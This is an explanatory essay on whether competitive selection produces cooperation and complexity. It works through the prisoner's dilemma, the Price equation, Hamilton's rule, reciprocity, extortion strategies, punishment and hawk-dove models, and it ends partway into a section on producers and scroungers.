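# Whether competitive selection leads to cooperation and complexity in the long run

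## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Life is organized into units within larger units. Genes probably copied themselves as separate molecules in the earliest life, but they are now joined together on chromosomes. The cells of animals, plants and fungi contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Those cells make up bodies, some insects live in colonies whose workers raise the queen's young instead of their own, and nearly all people live in states. At each step, units that had competed with one another, and often still could, came to work as parts of a larger unit.

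Several writers have generalized from this pattern, claiming that competition, if it runs long enough, produces larger and more complex cooperating wholes. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 4*, a course text on cooperation, makes nearly as strong a claim about the past, stating that new cooperative structures were part of every major transition in evolution (roughly, a change after which units that once reproduced separately reproduce only as parts of a larger unit). Critics answer that whatever copies itself best becomes common, and that thieves, parasites and conquerors are often very good at copying themselves.

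States fit the pattern loosely. The formation of a state is not a major transition in the strict sense, because citizens still have their own children and can sometimes leave.

### Selection, fitness and sums

Selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. A variant may be a gene, a custom, an AI system or a way of running a firm, so long as copies resemble their originals. Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring a variant leaves, so being selected or having high fitness does not imply strength, merit or happiness.

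Under selection, a variant's share of the population grows when its fitness is above the population average. A variant with a fitness of 3 spreads in a population that averages 2 and declines in one that averages 4. So a change that makes everyone better off can still lose to one that makes its bearer better off than its neighbours.

An interaction is positive-sum if the parties' gains and losses add up to more than zero, zero-sum if they add up to exactly zero, and negative-sum if they add up to less. Voluntary trade is normally positive-sum. Stealing a coin is zero-sum if gains and losses are counted in coins. A raid that burns half the grain the raiders came to steal is negative-sum, even if the raiders end up richer.

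In biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another party and that selection maintains at least partly because of that benefit. It does not require kindness and need not benefit outsiders, as when members of a raiding party cooperate with one another. To defect is to benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. Taking is broader than defecting and means gaining by removing resources from someone else, whether by theft, predation, parasitism or conquest.

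### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of why cooperation is hard is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Hochberg, in *Complexity in the Evolution of Cooperation*, dates the game to 1950 and treats it as the starting point for research into why individuals cooperate at all. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*).

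| Payoff to A | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| A defects | 5 | 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. They both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

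The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being exploited. Knight and colleagues add the usual condition that two cooperators earn more in total than an exploiter and a victim (here 6 against 5). Without it, players who met repeatedly could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

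The table also shows that the same act can be positive-sum or negative-sum, depending on the baseline. Relative to mutual defection, a player who exploits a cooperator gains 4 and the victim loses 1, for a total of plus 3. Relative to mutual cooperation, the exploiter gains 2 and the victim loses 3, for a total of minus 1. Anyone who says that positive-sum games accumulate over history should state the baseline and acknowledge that a positive total can leave somebody worse off.

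So far the players reason. Selection needs no reasoning, and the result gets worse without it. Jonah Wilberg (2025), in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, describes a very large population in which each individual always cooperates or always defects, meets partners at random, and reproduces in proportion to its payoff. Let *x* be the share of cooperators. With the payoffs above, a cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. The defector is ahead by 1 + *x*, whatever *x* is. The replicator equation, which makes a variant's growth depend on how far its fitness exceeds the population's average, then gives

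d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*),

which is negative for every mixed population. In discrete generations, a population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has 84 per cent in the next generation, then 75, 63, 48, 31, 16 and 5, and fewer than 1 per cent in the eighth. The average payoff falls from 2.9 to about 1 along the way. Selection has run exactly as advertised, and almost everyone is poorer.

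The table assumes that players are paired at random and meet only once. Wilberg grants that cooperation can survive when players remember past games or the population is spread out in space. The table therefore shows what a mechanism for cooperation has to overcome, but it doesn't refute the claim that competitive selection leads to cooperation in the long run.

### From Kropotkin to Wright

The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin made the best-known early case that evolution favours cooperation in *Mutual Aid* (1902). He was answering the biologist Thomas Huxley, who had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show. As a young man, Kropotkin had looked in Siberia for the bitter struggle between animals of the same species that Darwin's followers described, but he mostly found animals struggling against the climate, often together. He concluded that sociable species do best.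 His conclusion concerns the advantages of cooperation and has little to do with the size of cooperating groups. He thought the modern state had wrecked the guilds, village communes and free cities in which people used to help one another, so he would hardly have considered it a higher stage of cooperation.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued that evolution has a direction. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he wrote that matter grows more complex, that consciousness grows with complexity, and that humanity forms a thinking layer around the planet that converges on a final unity, the Omega Point. This is about the strongest version of the claim, and the worst supported. The biologist Peter Medawar reviewed the book savagely in 1961, and his complaint that Teilhard describes an endpoint but no testable mechanism is hard to answer.

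In *Nonzero* (2000), the American journalist Robert Wright uses game theory to explain the mechanism. He argues that inventions such as writing, money and better transport keep creating chances for mutual gain. Societies that organise to take those chances grow richer and stronger, and their neighbours must copy them, join them or collapse. War harms the groups that fight it, but a common enemy also gives people within each group a strong reason to cooperate.

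John Stewart, an Australian writer, published *Evolution's Arrow* in the same year. He takes defectors more seriously than Wright does. He argues that cooperation is productive but fails as long as free riders can share the benefits without contributing. It succeeds when a manager, his term for anything with power over the group, can reward those who contribute and restrain those who don't. The manager lives off the group's output, so it gains by making the group work well. Stewart sees this arrangement in cells as well as governments, and expects it to extend to the whole planet. The worry is that a manager with that much power could also take the group's output without helping the group.

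### Two essays by Scott Alexander

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has written both the gloomy and the hopeful reading, a year apart, and together they show how much the conclusion depends on what one examines.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, uses the name of a Canaanite god, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for the process that leaves people stuck with systems that nobody wants. In one of his examples, a few rats land on an island full of food and spend their leisure making art. Their numbers grow until the food runs short. One sect then gives up art to forage, and its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out. Alexander gives similar examples of employers who would like to pay better wages, countries that arm because their neighbours do, and cancer cells that outgrow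 the cells around them until the body dies.

Alexander gives four reasons why the world is not already that bad. Sometimes there are spare resources, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and feeds the animals there. Physical limits sometimes restrain cruelty, since even a slave has to eat and sleep. Firms and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want. People can also coordinate, if they have agreements and a way to enforce them. He expects technology to use up the spare resources, remove the physical limits, and make workers and customers dispensable. His remaining hope is that a single superintelligent "Gardener" with human values will shut the competition down.

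*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls this too pessimistic and suggests that avoiding the conclusion takes little more than lowering the assumed selfishness from 100 per cent to 95. That objection is fair if the argument rests on greedy motives, but it doesn't apply to the version that rests on selection. There the outcome depends on whether the unselfish 5 per cent leave as many copies as the rest, and in the simple model even a 90 per cent majority of cooperators doesn't last. Richard Ngo, as Wilberg reports, objects that failure to coordinate is merely the default, like the lack of flying cars, and needs no dark force to explain it. Wilberg answers that selection is a single process, with an equation, and that the rats, the firms and the tumours are all cases of it.

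*The Goddess of Everything Else* (Alexander, 2015) presents the hopeful view as a fable. One goddess commands all creatures to kill, consume, multiply and conquer, and another stands for everything else worth having. The second goddess never asks anyone to disobey the first. She shows single cells how to join into bodies, which multiply far more than the cells that stayed in the swamp. The first goddess responds with tumours, but most bodies survive. Animals form packs and hives, and the packs last despite the strain of freeloaders. Tribes slaughter one another, and the winners absorb the losers. Tribes become civilisations because rulers who follow the second goddess end up with larger empires and more wealth. Eventually people spread across the stars, free of the drive to multiply and conquer.

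The fable and the gloomy essay describe the same process until the last step. Cancer appears in both. Within a body, the cells that copy themselves fastest gain on their neighbours, while bodies that keep their cells in check leave more young. The outcome depends on which kind of competition is stronger. Until the ending, cooperators in *The Goddess of Everything Else* win by outbreeding or outfighting their rivals. The final freedom from breeding and fighting doesn't follow from those victories, and one reader objected in the comments that spreading over countless stars sounds a good deal like multiplying and conquering.

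### Four claims that travel together

The hopeful view of competitive selection combines four separate claims: that complexity rises, that cooperation keeps emerging at larger and larger scales, that those who take from others lose out, and that the outcome is good for those who live in it. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

To show that complexity rises, researchers have to choose a measure before they examine the evidence, such as the number of cell types in a body or the number of levels of nested parts. They also have to specify whether they mean that the most complex organisms became more complex or that organisms in general did. Bacteria are still everywhere, so the existence of elephants doesn't show that average complexity rose. And since the claim is that selection causes the rise, a rise due to chance wouldn't support it.

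The evidence for recurring cooperation would be separate origins in lineages that did not inherit it from a common ancestor, together with a mechanism that works at more than one scale. Failures and reversals also have to be counted, because ten independent successes are far stronger evidence if a dozen lineages had the chance than if ten million did.

"Takers lose" could mean that takers die out, that they stay rare, or that better organised rivals beat them. A fair test measures their fitness both when they are common and when they are rare, since a thief may do badly among other thieves but very well among honest people. Alexander's fable complicates the claim further, because its tribes grow partly by conquest. If cooperation reaches larger scales this way, it does so because some takers win.

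Fitness data alone cannot show that the outcome is good. That takes evidence about health, freedom and suffering, and a moral standard to judge it by. Alexander says farming peoples displaced foragers because farming was more competitive, though foraging may have been the better life. If so, societies grew larger and more complex while their members fared worse. He also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who refuses or fails to enforce the rule. The citizens enforce the rule very effectively, though they all hate the country. Outsiders' welfare matters too. Another reader of the fable noticed that the other animals drop out of the story once the tribes begin to unite.

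### Has happened, tends to happen, must happen

Writers on this subject easily shift between claiming that competitive selection has led to cooperation and complexity, that it tends to, and that it must. Fossils or historical records can establish the first claim. The second requires repeated trials or a mechanism whose conditions are common. Wright's "destiny" is a claim of this second kind. He compares it to a poppy seed's destiny, which is to become a poppy, although many seeds are eaten instead. The third claim requires ruling out every other stable outcome. The model in which defectors take over already describes one, so the unconditional "must" fails on theoretical grounds alone.

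Cooperation that has lasted a long time may have just been lucky. Wilberg points out that examples of cooperation don't refute the gloomy essay unless they would survive the end of a period of plenty, and he wonders how much of modern cooperation depends on fossil fuels. This is a serious worry about the last few centuries, but much less of one about animal bodies, which have held together for hundreds of millions of years, including many when food was scarce.

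The record has another bias, which more fossils won't remove. Anyone who studies the history of life is made of cooperating complex cells. If observers need such cells, every observer will find that complex cells arose in their own ancestry, whether this happens on nine in ten planets with life or one in a million. The mere fact that it happened in human ancestry is therefore almost no evidence of how likely it was, unless one accepts the disputed principle that existing at all is evidence for theories with many observers in them. The physicist Brandon Carter made a similar point in 1983 about the evolution of intelligence.

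The discount doesn't apply to steps that happened outside human ancestry. Kelp and mushrooms became multicellular separately from animals, and ants and termites evolved colonies independently of each other, so these cases are much stronger evidence than the steps in human ancestry. States are a mixed case, because people existed long before states did, but most people with the time to write books about the direction of evolution have lived in one.

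## How selection can favour those who help

In the model where defectors take over, everyone is equally likely to meet a cooperator, so defectors receive as much help as cooperators do without giving up anything to help others. Two changes can reverse this result. Cooperators may meet one another more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment, so that more of the help goes to other cooperators. Or a helper may get something back later, either from the individual it helped or somebody else.

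### Losing in every group, gaining overall

George Price, an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London in the late 1960s, found an equation that separates the part of any evolutionary change due to selection from everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose that a population consists of groups. Group *i* holds a share *q*ᵢ of the population, a share *z*ᵢ of its members cooperate, and its members leave *w*ᵢ offspring each on average. The average for the whole population is *w̄*. In the next generation the group's descendants make up a share *q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w̄* of the population, and a share *z*ᵢ′ of them cooperate. The overall share of cooperators has then changed by

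Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ′ − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ.

Adding and subtracting Σ *q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ splits the change in two:

Δ*z̄* = Σ (*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ′(*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ).

The first sum is the change that comes from some groups growing faster than others, and the second is the change inside groups. Multiplying by *w̄* and using statistical notation gives the usual form:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. The other term is the average change within groups, weighted towards fast-growing groups, and it is negative if cooperators do worse than the defectors around them. So the share of cooperators can fall in every group and still rise in the whole population if cooperative groups grow fast enough.

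In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 members each, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. Each member has 1 offspring plus twice the fraction of cooperators in its group, minus 0.2 if it cooperates.

| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
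| Cooperators in the next generation | 192 of 244 (78.7%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |

Defectors do better in both groups, yet the overall share of cooperators rises by nearly seven percentage points because group A grows much faster than group B. In Price's equation, the covariance is 0.162 and the within-group term is −0.032. Dividing their sum, 0.13, by the average fitness of 1.9 gives the rise of 0.068. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every part of a data set reverses in the total.

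The gain doesn't last if the groups just keep growing. The overall share of cooperators reaches 70 per cent in the fifth generation, but by then group A makes up nearly the whole population, and defectors are still gaining inside it. The share falls below half by the sixteenth generation and keeps falling towards zero. Cooperators need new groups that differ from one another. In this example, at least a tenth of the variation in cooperation has to lie between groups (in the two starting groups, 36 per cent does). Shuffling everyone into random groups of 100 would leave only about 1 per cent of the variation between groups. Random groups that grow from fewer than ten founders would vary enough, because small samples differ a lot by chance.

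The equation is an identity, so it also holds for populations in which cooperators die out. Frank quotes a complaint by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the journalist Roger Highfield that people who use it wrongly think they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent. Frank answers that he was calling it a mathematical tautology long before its critics did, and that mathematicians often find out what matters by restating a thing in an equivalent form. He is right about the equation, though some of its uses deserve the criticism. In the example above, the prediction came entirely from the assumption about fitness. Anyone who claims that cooperation tends to win must still show that cooperative groups grow faster and that groups keep differing.

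### Bacteria in 288 wells

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, built a version of the example with two engineered strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers made a signalling molecule that leaks out of the cell and switches on resistance to an antibiotic in every cell it reaches. Nonproducers responded to the molecule but didn't use resources to make it.

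The team mixed the strains in different proportions and grew the mixtures in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers grew faster than producers within the mixtures, but mixtures that started with more producers grew much larger. The correlation between the starting share of producers and growth was 0.988. When the team pooled ten mixtures, the overall share of producers had risen by about 10 percentage points on average.

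The experimenters had chosen the proportions in that trial, but they then let chance set them by diluting a mixture so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only two or three founding cells on average. Some wells got only producers and some got none. After the cells had multiplied and been exposed to the antibiotic, the team pooled them and used the pool to start the next 288 wells. Producers rose from 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in five rounds.

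This is good evidence that the mechanism works in real organisms, but the setting was artificial because the experimenters did the pooling and diluting. The timing also mattered. Cultures that grow until they run out of room reach similar sizes whether they began with 20 or 80 per cent producers, so cooperative groups lose their advantage. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes how bacteria can produce the necessary variation without an experimenter. If the shared good protects cells from being killed, the spread of cheats makes the population crash. The small remnants differ by chance, and those with more cooperators can recover. A rise in cheating may then come just before a recovery of cooperation, but only where populations are spread out in space and cells can't survive without the shared good.

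### Hamilton's rule and Nowak's other four

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton published the best-known condition for the evolution of helping in 1964. If helping costs the helper *c* and gives the recipient *b*, both measured in fitness, selection favours it when

*r* > *c*/*b*.

Here *r* is relatedness, which Nowak (2006) defines in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* as the probability of sharing a gene. It is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. Nowak quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who reportedly said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

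The rule follows from the Price equation, and *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) also derives it this way for two levels of selection. Let *V* be the total variation in cooperation and *r* the fraction of it that lies between groups. In the two-group example, the between-group term is (*b* − *c*)*rV* and the within-group term is −*c*(1 − *r*)*V*. These sum to (*rb* − *c*)*V*, which is positive exactly when *r* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, and the groups started with *r* = 0.36. The calculation does not require family ties. Relatives are only the most common case of individuals who are more alike than random members of the population.

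Nowak gives four more mechanisms and a condition for each. He derives the conditions from simplified models in which every act of help lowers the helper's fitness by one fixed amount and raises the recipient's by another.

| Mechanism | Condition | What the symbol means | What helpers gain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | relatedness of helper and recipient | assortment |
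| Direct reciprocity | *δ* > *c*/*b* | chance that the same two meet again | a return from the recipient |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | chance of knowing another's reputation | a return from third parties |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | average number of neighbours | assortment in clusters |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n* is the maximum group size, *m* the number of groups | assortment in groups that grow and split |

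Suppose an act lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Selection then favours helping full siblings but not cousins. For reciprocity to work, the chance of meeting again, or of knowing the other's reputation, must be greater than one in three. On a network, each individual must have fewer than three neighbours. In the group model, the maximum group size must be less than twice the number of groups, so cooperation does best with many small groups.

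Returns can sustain cooperation but, unlike assortment, have trouble starting it. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, point out that a population of defectors is always stable against rare reciprocators, however often the same pair meets, because a lone reciprocator has nobody to reciprocate with. Under Nowak's conditions for kin, network and group selection, by contrast, cooperators do better than defectors from the beginning. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, group the five rules the same way. They find that the two kinds of reciprocity weaken only the temptation to exploit a cooperator, while the other three rules also weaken the fear of being exploited.

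The conditions are more complicated outside the simplified models. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Taylor and Nowak's formulas imply that cooperators can invade a population of defectors once relatedness exceeds 1/4, but can't keep defectors out until it exceeds 2/3. Full siblings fall in between, so a population in which siblings play each other ends up with both types. The network rule also depends on how individuals replace one another. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues, who derived it in 2006, assumed that an individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. If an individual instead reproduces first and its offspring replaces a neighbour, clustering no longer helps cooperators in their model, because they mostly displace other cooperators.

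### Kin selection or group selection?

Biologists have argued for decades about whether kin selection and group selection are two processes or one. Hamilton reworked his theory with Price's equation in the 1970s, and many later biologists concluded that kin and group selection are different ways of counting the same births. The derivation above supports this view, since the gain to cooperative groups equals the gain to relatives.

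Taylor and Nowak think it is wrong to treat kin selection and group selection as the same. They accept that kin-selection methods apply widely but deny that kinship therefore drives all cooperation, and they note that groups which split and die out have a different structure from families or networks. In 2010, Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson went further, arguing in *Nature* that the standard calculations of kin selection need restrictive assumptions and add nothing to an ordinary model of selection. The following year, 137 biologists signed a reply defending kin-selection theory as fully general and citing its successful predictions, such as those about the sex ratios that insects produce.

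Much of this dispute is over words. Richerson and colleagues (2003) follow Price in using "group selection" for selection on heritable variation at any level above the individual, and by that definition a family can be a group. But there is also a real disagreement about method. Hamilton's rule holds in nearly every case if *b* and *c* are defined as whatever values a statistical fit produces, but then nobody knows them before seeing the outcome. Even with simple definitions they are hard to measure, as Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2010) acknowledge in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system*. Whether cooperation spreads in the long run doesn't depend on which side is right. On either account, cooperators have to keep directing their help towards other cooperators, and selection doesn't favour helping anyone else.

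### How likely must another meeting be?

In a repeated game, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *δ*, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds on average, and that the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, and each has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − *δ*). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Tit-for-tat therefore does better against tit-for-tat than constant defection does if 3 > 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which means *δ* > 1/2.

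A player who defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones is harder for tit-for-tat to resist than an unconditional defector. Against tit-for-tat, this player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *δ*²). Tit-for-tat does better than that against itself only if 3(1 + *δ*) > 5, or *δ* > 2/3. Robert Axelrod proved that no other strategy requires a higher *δ*, so with these payoffs tit-for-tat can resist any rare invader once games last more than three rounds on average.

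Reciprocity is harder to get started. If *δ* is 0.9 and partners meet at random, tit-for-tat players do better than unconditional defectors only when they make up more than 1/17 of the population. A smaller number can still succeed if they seek each other out, and they need to play only about one game in twenty with one another.

Axelrod ran computer tournaments between strategies. In the first, described in Nashpy's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, 14 submitted strategies and a random player that Axelrod added each played every other for 200 rounds. Some entries were elaborate, and one ran a statistical test to check whether its opponent was playing at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, got the highest average score. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) reports that Rapoport entered it again in a second, larger tournament, where all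 the contestants knew the results of the first, and it won again.

Tit-for-tat never scores more than its opponent in a game, because it never defects more often. It won the tournaments because both sides scored well in many of its games, while more aggressive strategies lowered each other's scores. This is similar to the two-group example, with games in place of groups. Tit-for-tat's success also depended on which other strategies were entered. Axelrod notes that a more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th.

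Mistakes are tit-for-tat's main weakness. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident stops them. Nowak describes two successors. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two times in three if the benefit is three times the cost. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move did well and switches otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, do badly and return to cooperation. But win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round with someone who always defects, so it does badly where defectors are common. Nowak suggests that tit-for-tat is better at starting cooperation and win-stay, lose-shift at maintaining it.

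### Extortion and generosity

For thirty years the lesson of the repeated game seemed to be that nice, firm and forgiving players do well. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that it also has room for extortion. They discovered a class of strategies, called zero-determinant strategies after a step in the proof, with which one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) sets out the definitions. With the usual payoffs, an extortioner *X* enforces on its opponent *Y*

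*s*ₓ − 1 = *χ*(*s*ᵧ − 1), with *χ* > 1,

where *s* is a player's average score and 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. Whatever the victim gains above 1, the extortioner gains *χ* times as much.

One such strategy has *χ* = 3. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the other player, and never after mutual defection. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that the victim's best reply to an extortioner is to always cooperate, which gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would. With this strategy, the extortioner then averages 3.73 and the victim 1.91. The victim can score above 1 only by also raising the extortioner's score.

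Extortioners do much worse in a population than in a single game. When two of them meet, each tries to get *χ* times the other's surplus, and both can succeed only if both score 1. Tit-for-tat also holds an extortioner to 1, because it forces equal scores. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that tit-for-tat is also an effective defence when players move in turn. A victim who recognises the extortion can also refuse to cooperate. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) compares this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept a small share or leave both with little.

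Experiments with people have given mixed results. In the first, by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, and generosity earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite and suggests that players in the earlier experiment may not have had enough chances to learn. That is plausible, since extortion earns the most against someone who gradually learns that giving in is profitable, and does badly against people who would rather lose money than be cheated.

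*From extortion to generosity* (2013), by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, applies Press and Dyson's mathematics to generous strategies. A generous strategy enforces 3 − *s*ₓ = *χ*(3 − *s*ᵧ), so when the players earn less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, the generous one bears most of the loss. Two generous players get 3 each, whereas two extortioners get 1 each. In Stewart and Plotkin's evolving populations, generous strategies resisted replacement by others and could displace every uncooperative zero-determinant strategy, except when the population was very small.

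Stewart and Plotkin's later paper, *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), casts doubt on how long such cooperation lasts. Most models keep the payoffs fixed while strategies evolve. Stewart and Plotkin let the payoffs evolve too, assuming that individuals must give up more to make their help more valuable. Larger contributions can spread among cooperators, but they also make it more tempting to take the help and give nothing. Cooperation collapsed in many of their simulation runs, and the average payoff could fall even while the possible reward for mutual cooperation was rising. The result depends on how steeply the helper's sacrifice rises with the benefit provided. It is still a strong reason not to extrapolate from a fixed game to the long run, because organisms and societies change what they can offer each other over long periods.

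### Punishment, for cooperation or anything else

Reciprocity works poorly in large groups. If one member of a group of fifty shirks, another can retaliate by withholding work, but that also hurts the 48 who did nothing wrong. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) analysed penalties that fall only on the shirker. They found that cooperation can be stable in large groups if the punishment is severe enough and people also punish those who fail to punish.

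That second condition addresses the problem that punishing takes effort and can be dangerous, while everyone in the group enjoys the resulting good behaviour. People who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can therefore exploit those who do it (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). If punishers gain more from punishing than they lose by it, punishment can spread at first, but only up to a modest frequency.

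Researchers have proposed several ways that selection could favour those who help. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argue in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that cooperating uses up an individual's resources however few defectors there are, whereas punishing does so only when somebody defects, which hardly ever happens where punishers are common. The disadvantage of punishers within a group therefore becomes very small, and even weak selection between groups can outweigh it. In a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles, summarised in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, group members punish together, so no one has to punish a cheat alone.

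Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that punishment and cooperation can evolve without selection between groups. In their simulations, punishers may let some offences pass, punished free riders can reform, and each individual belongs to several groups. Punishment and cooperation then evolve by ordinary selection on individuals. These assumptions are closer to human life than those of the older models. They also let punishers gain from punishing, because free riders who reform go on to do work that benefits whoever punished them.

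Punishment can sustain harmful rules as well as cooperation, which is why Boyd and Richerson's title includes the words "(or Anything Else)". Suppose that obeying a rule sets a person back by *k* and that the penalty for breaking it sets them back by *f*. People do better by obeying if *f* > *k*, and if those who won't enforce the rule are also punished, people can do better by enforcing it too. Neither result depends on the rule being beneficial. The same system that makes people share food or keep an irrigation ditch clear can make them fight duels, fast or persecute their neighbours. Alexander's imaginary country of people who give themselves electric shocks is a stable outcome of this kind. Competition between groups may remove some harmful rules, if the groups that have them shrink or if their members copy more successful neighbours. But a rule can make people miserable without making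 their group less competitive, and competition between groups won't remove a rule like that.

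## When taking from others pays, and what limits it

Selection doesn't necessarily favour or eliminate takers. Taking usually benefits takers most when they are rare, because they have many victims and few rivals. As takers spread, they meet each other more often and find less to take. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. In the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, a defector's advantage over cooperators shrinks as defectors spread but never disappears. In many other situations, the advantage becomes a disadvantage as takers spread, and takers and their victims coexist.

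### Hawks and doves

In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price published a model of why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle disputes without using them. In the textbook version, two animals compete for a prize, such as food, worth 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its fitness by 4 units. A dove puts on a display but retreats if the other animal attacks.

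| Payoff to A | B is a hawk | B is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A is a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| A is a dove | 0 | 1 |

Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so each expects to lose 1. Two doves get 1 each on average. (A negative payoff is a deduction from whatever fitness the animal gets from the rest of its life.)

Let *p* be the share of hawks, and suppose that animals meet at random. On average, a hawk then gets −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*, and a dove gets 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/2. Hawks do better when *p* is below 1/2 and doves do better when it is above, so selection moves any mixed population towards half hawks and half doves.

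The average payoff in the population is 1 − 2*p*². It falls from 1 when all the animals are doves to 0.5 when half are hawks, so selection halves the average without making hawks any better off than doves. If the population starts with only hawks, selection raises the average from −1 to 0.5, which is still half of what doves alone would get.

If winning adds a prize *V* to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts a larger amount *C*, hawks settle at a share of *V*/*C* and the average payoff is (*V*/2)(1 − *V*/*C*). With a prize of 2, if an injury subtracts 8 instead of 4, only a quarter of the animals are hawks and the average rises to 0.75. More dangerous fights leave the population better off because fewer animals are willing to fight. If an injury subtracts less than the prize adds, hawks take over completely. For example, when an injury subtracts 1, two hawks expect 0.5 each, and the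 payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Maynard Smith also considered animals that fight when they own the prize and give way when they are intruders. If each animal is the owner half the time, two of these animals never fight, and each averages 1. A hawk that meets one of them wins 2 when the hawk is the owner and loses an average of 1 when it is the intruder, so it averages 0.5. A dove also averages 0.5. Respect for ownership can therefore stop both hawks and doves from spreading, even though nobody enforces it. The opposite rule, under which owners always give way, is equally stable in the model but seems to be much rarer in nature. One likely reason is that real owners are often stronger than intruders or have more to lose, so some intruders that appear to respect ownership are just avoiding a stronger opponent.

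### Finders and followers

Many animals take from others without fighting. In 1981, Chris Barnard and Richard Sibly described how some captive house sparrows search for food while others watch them and join in when they find it. Barnard and Sibly named the searchers producers and the watchers scroungers.

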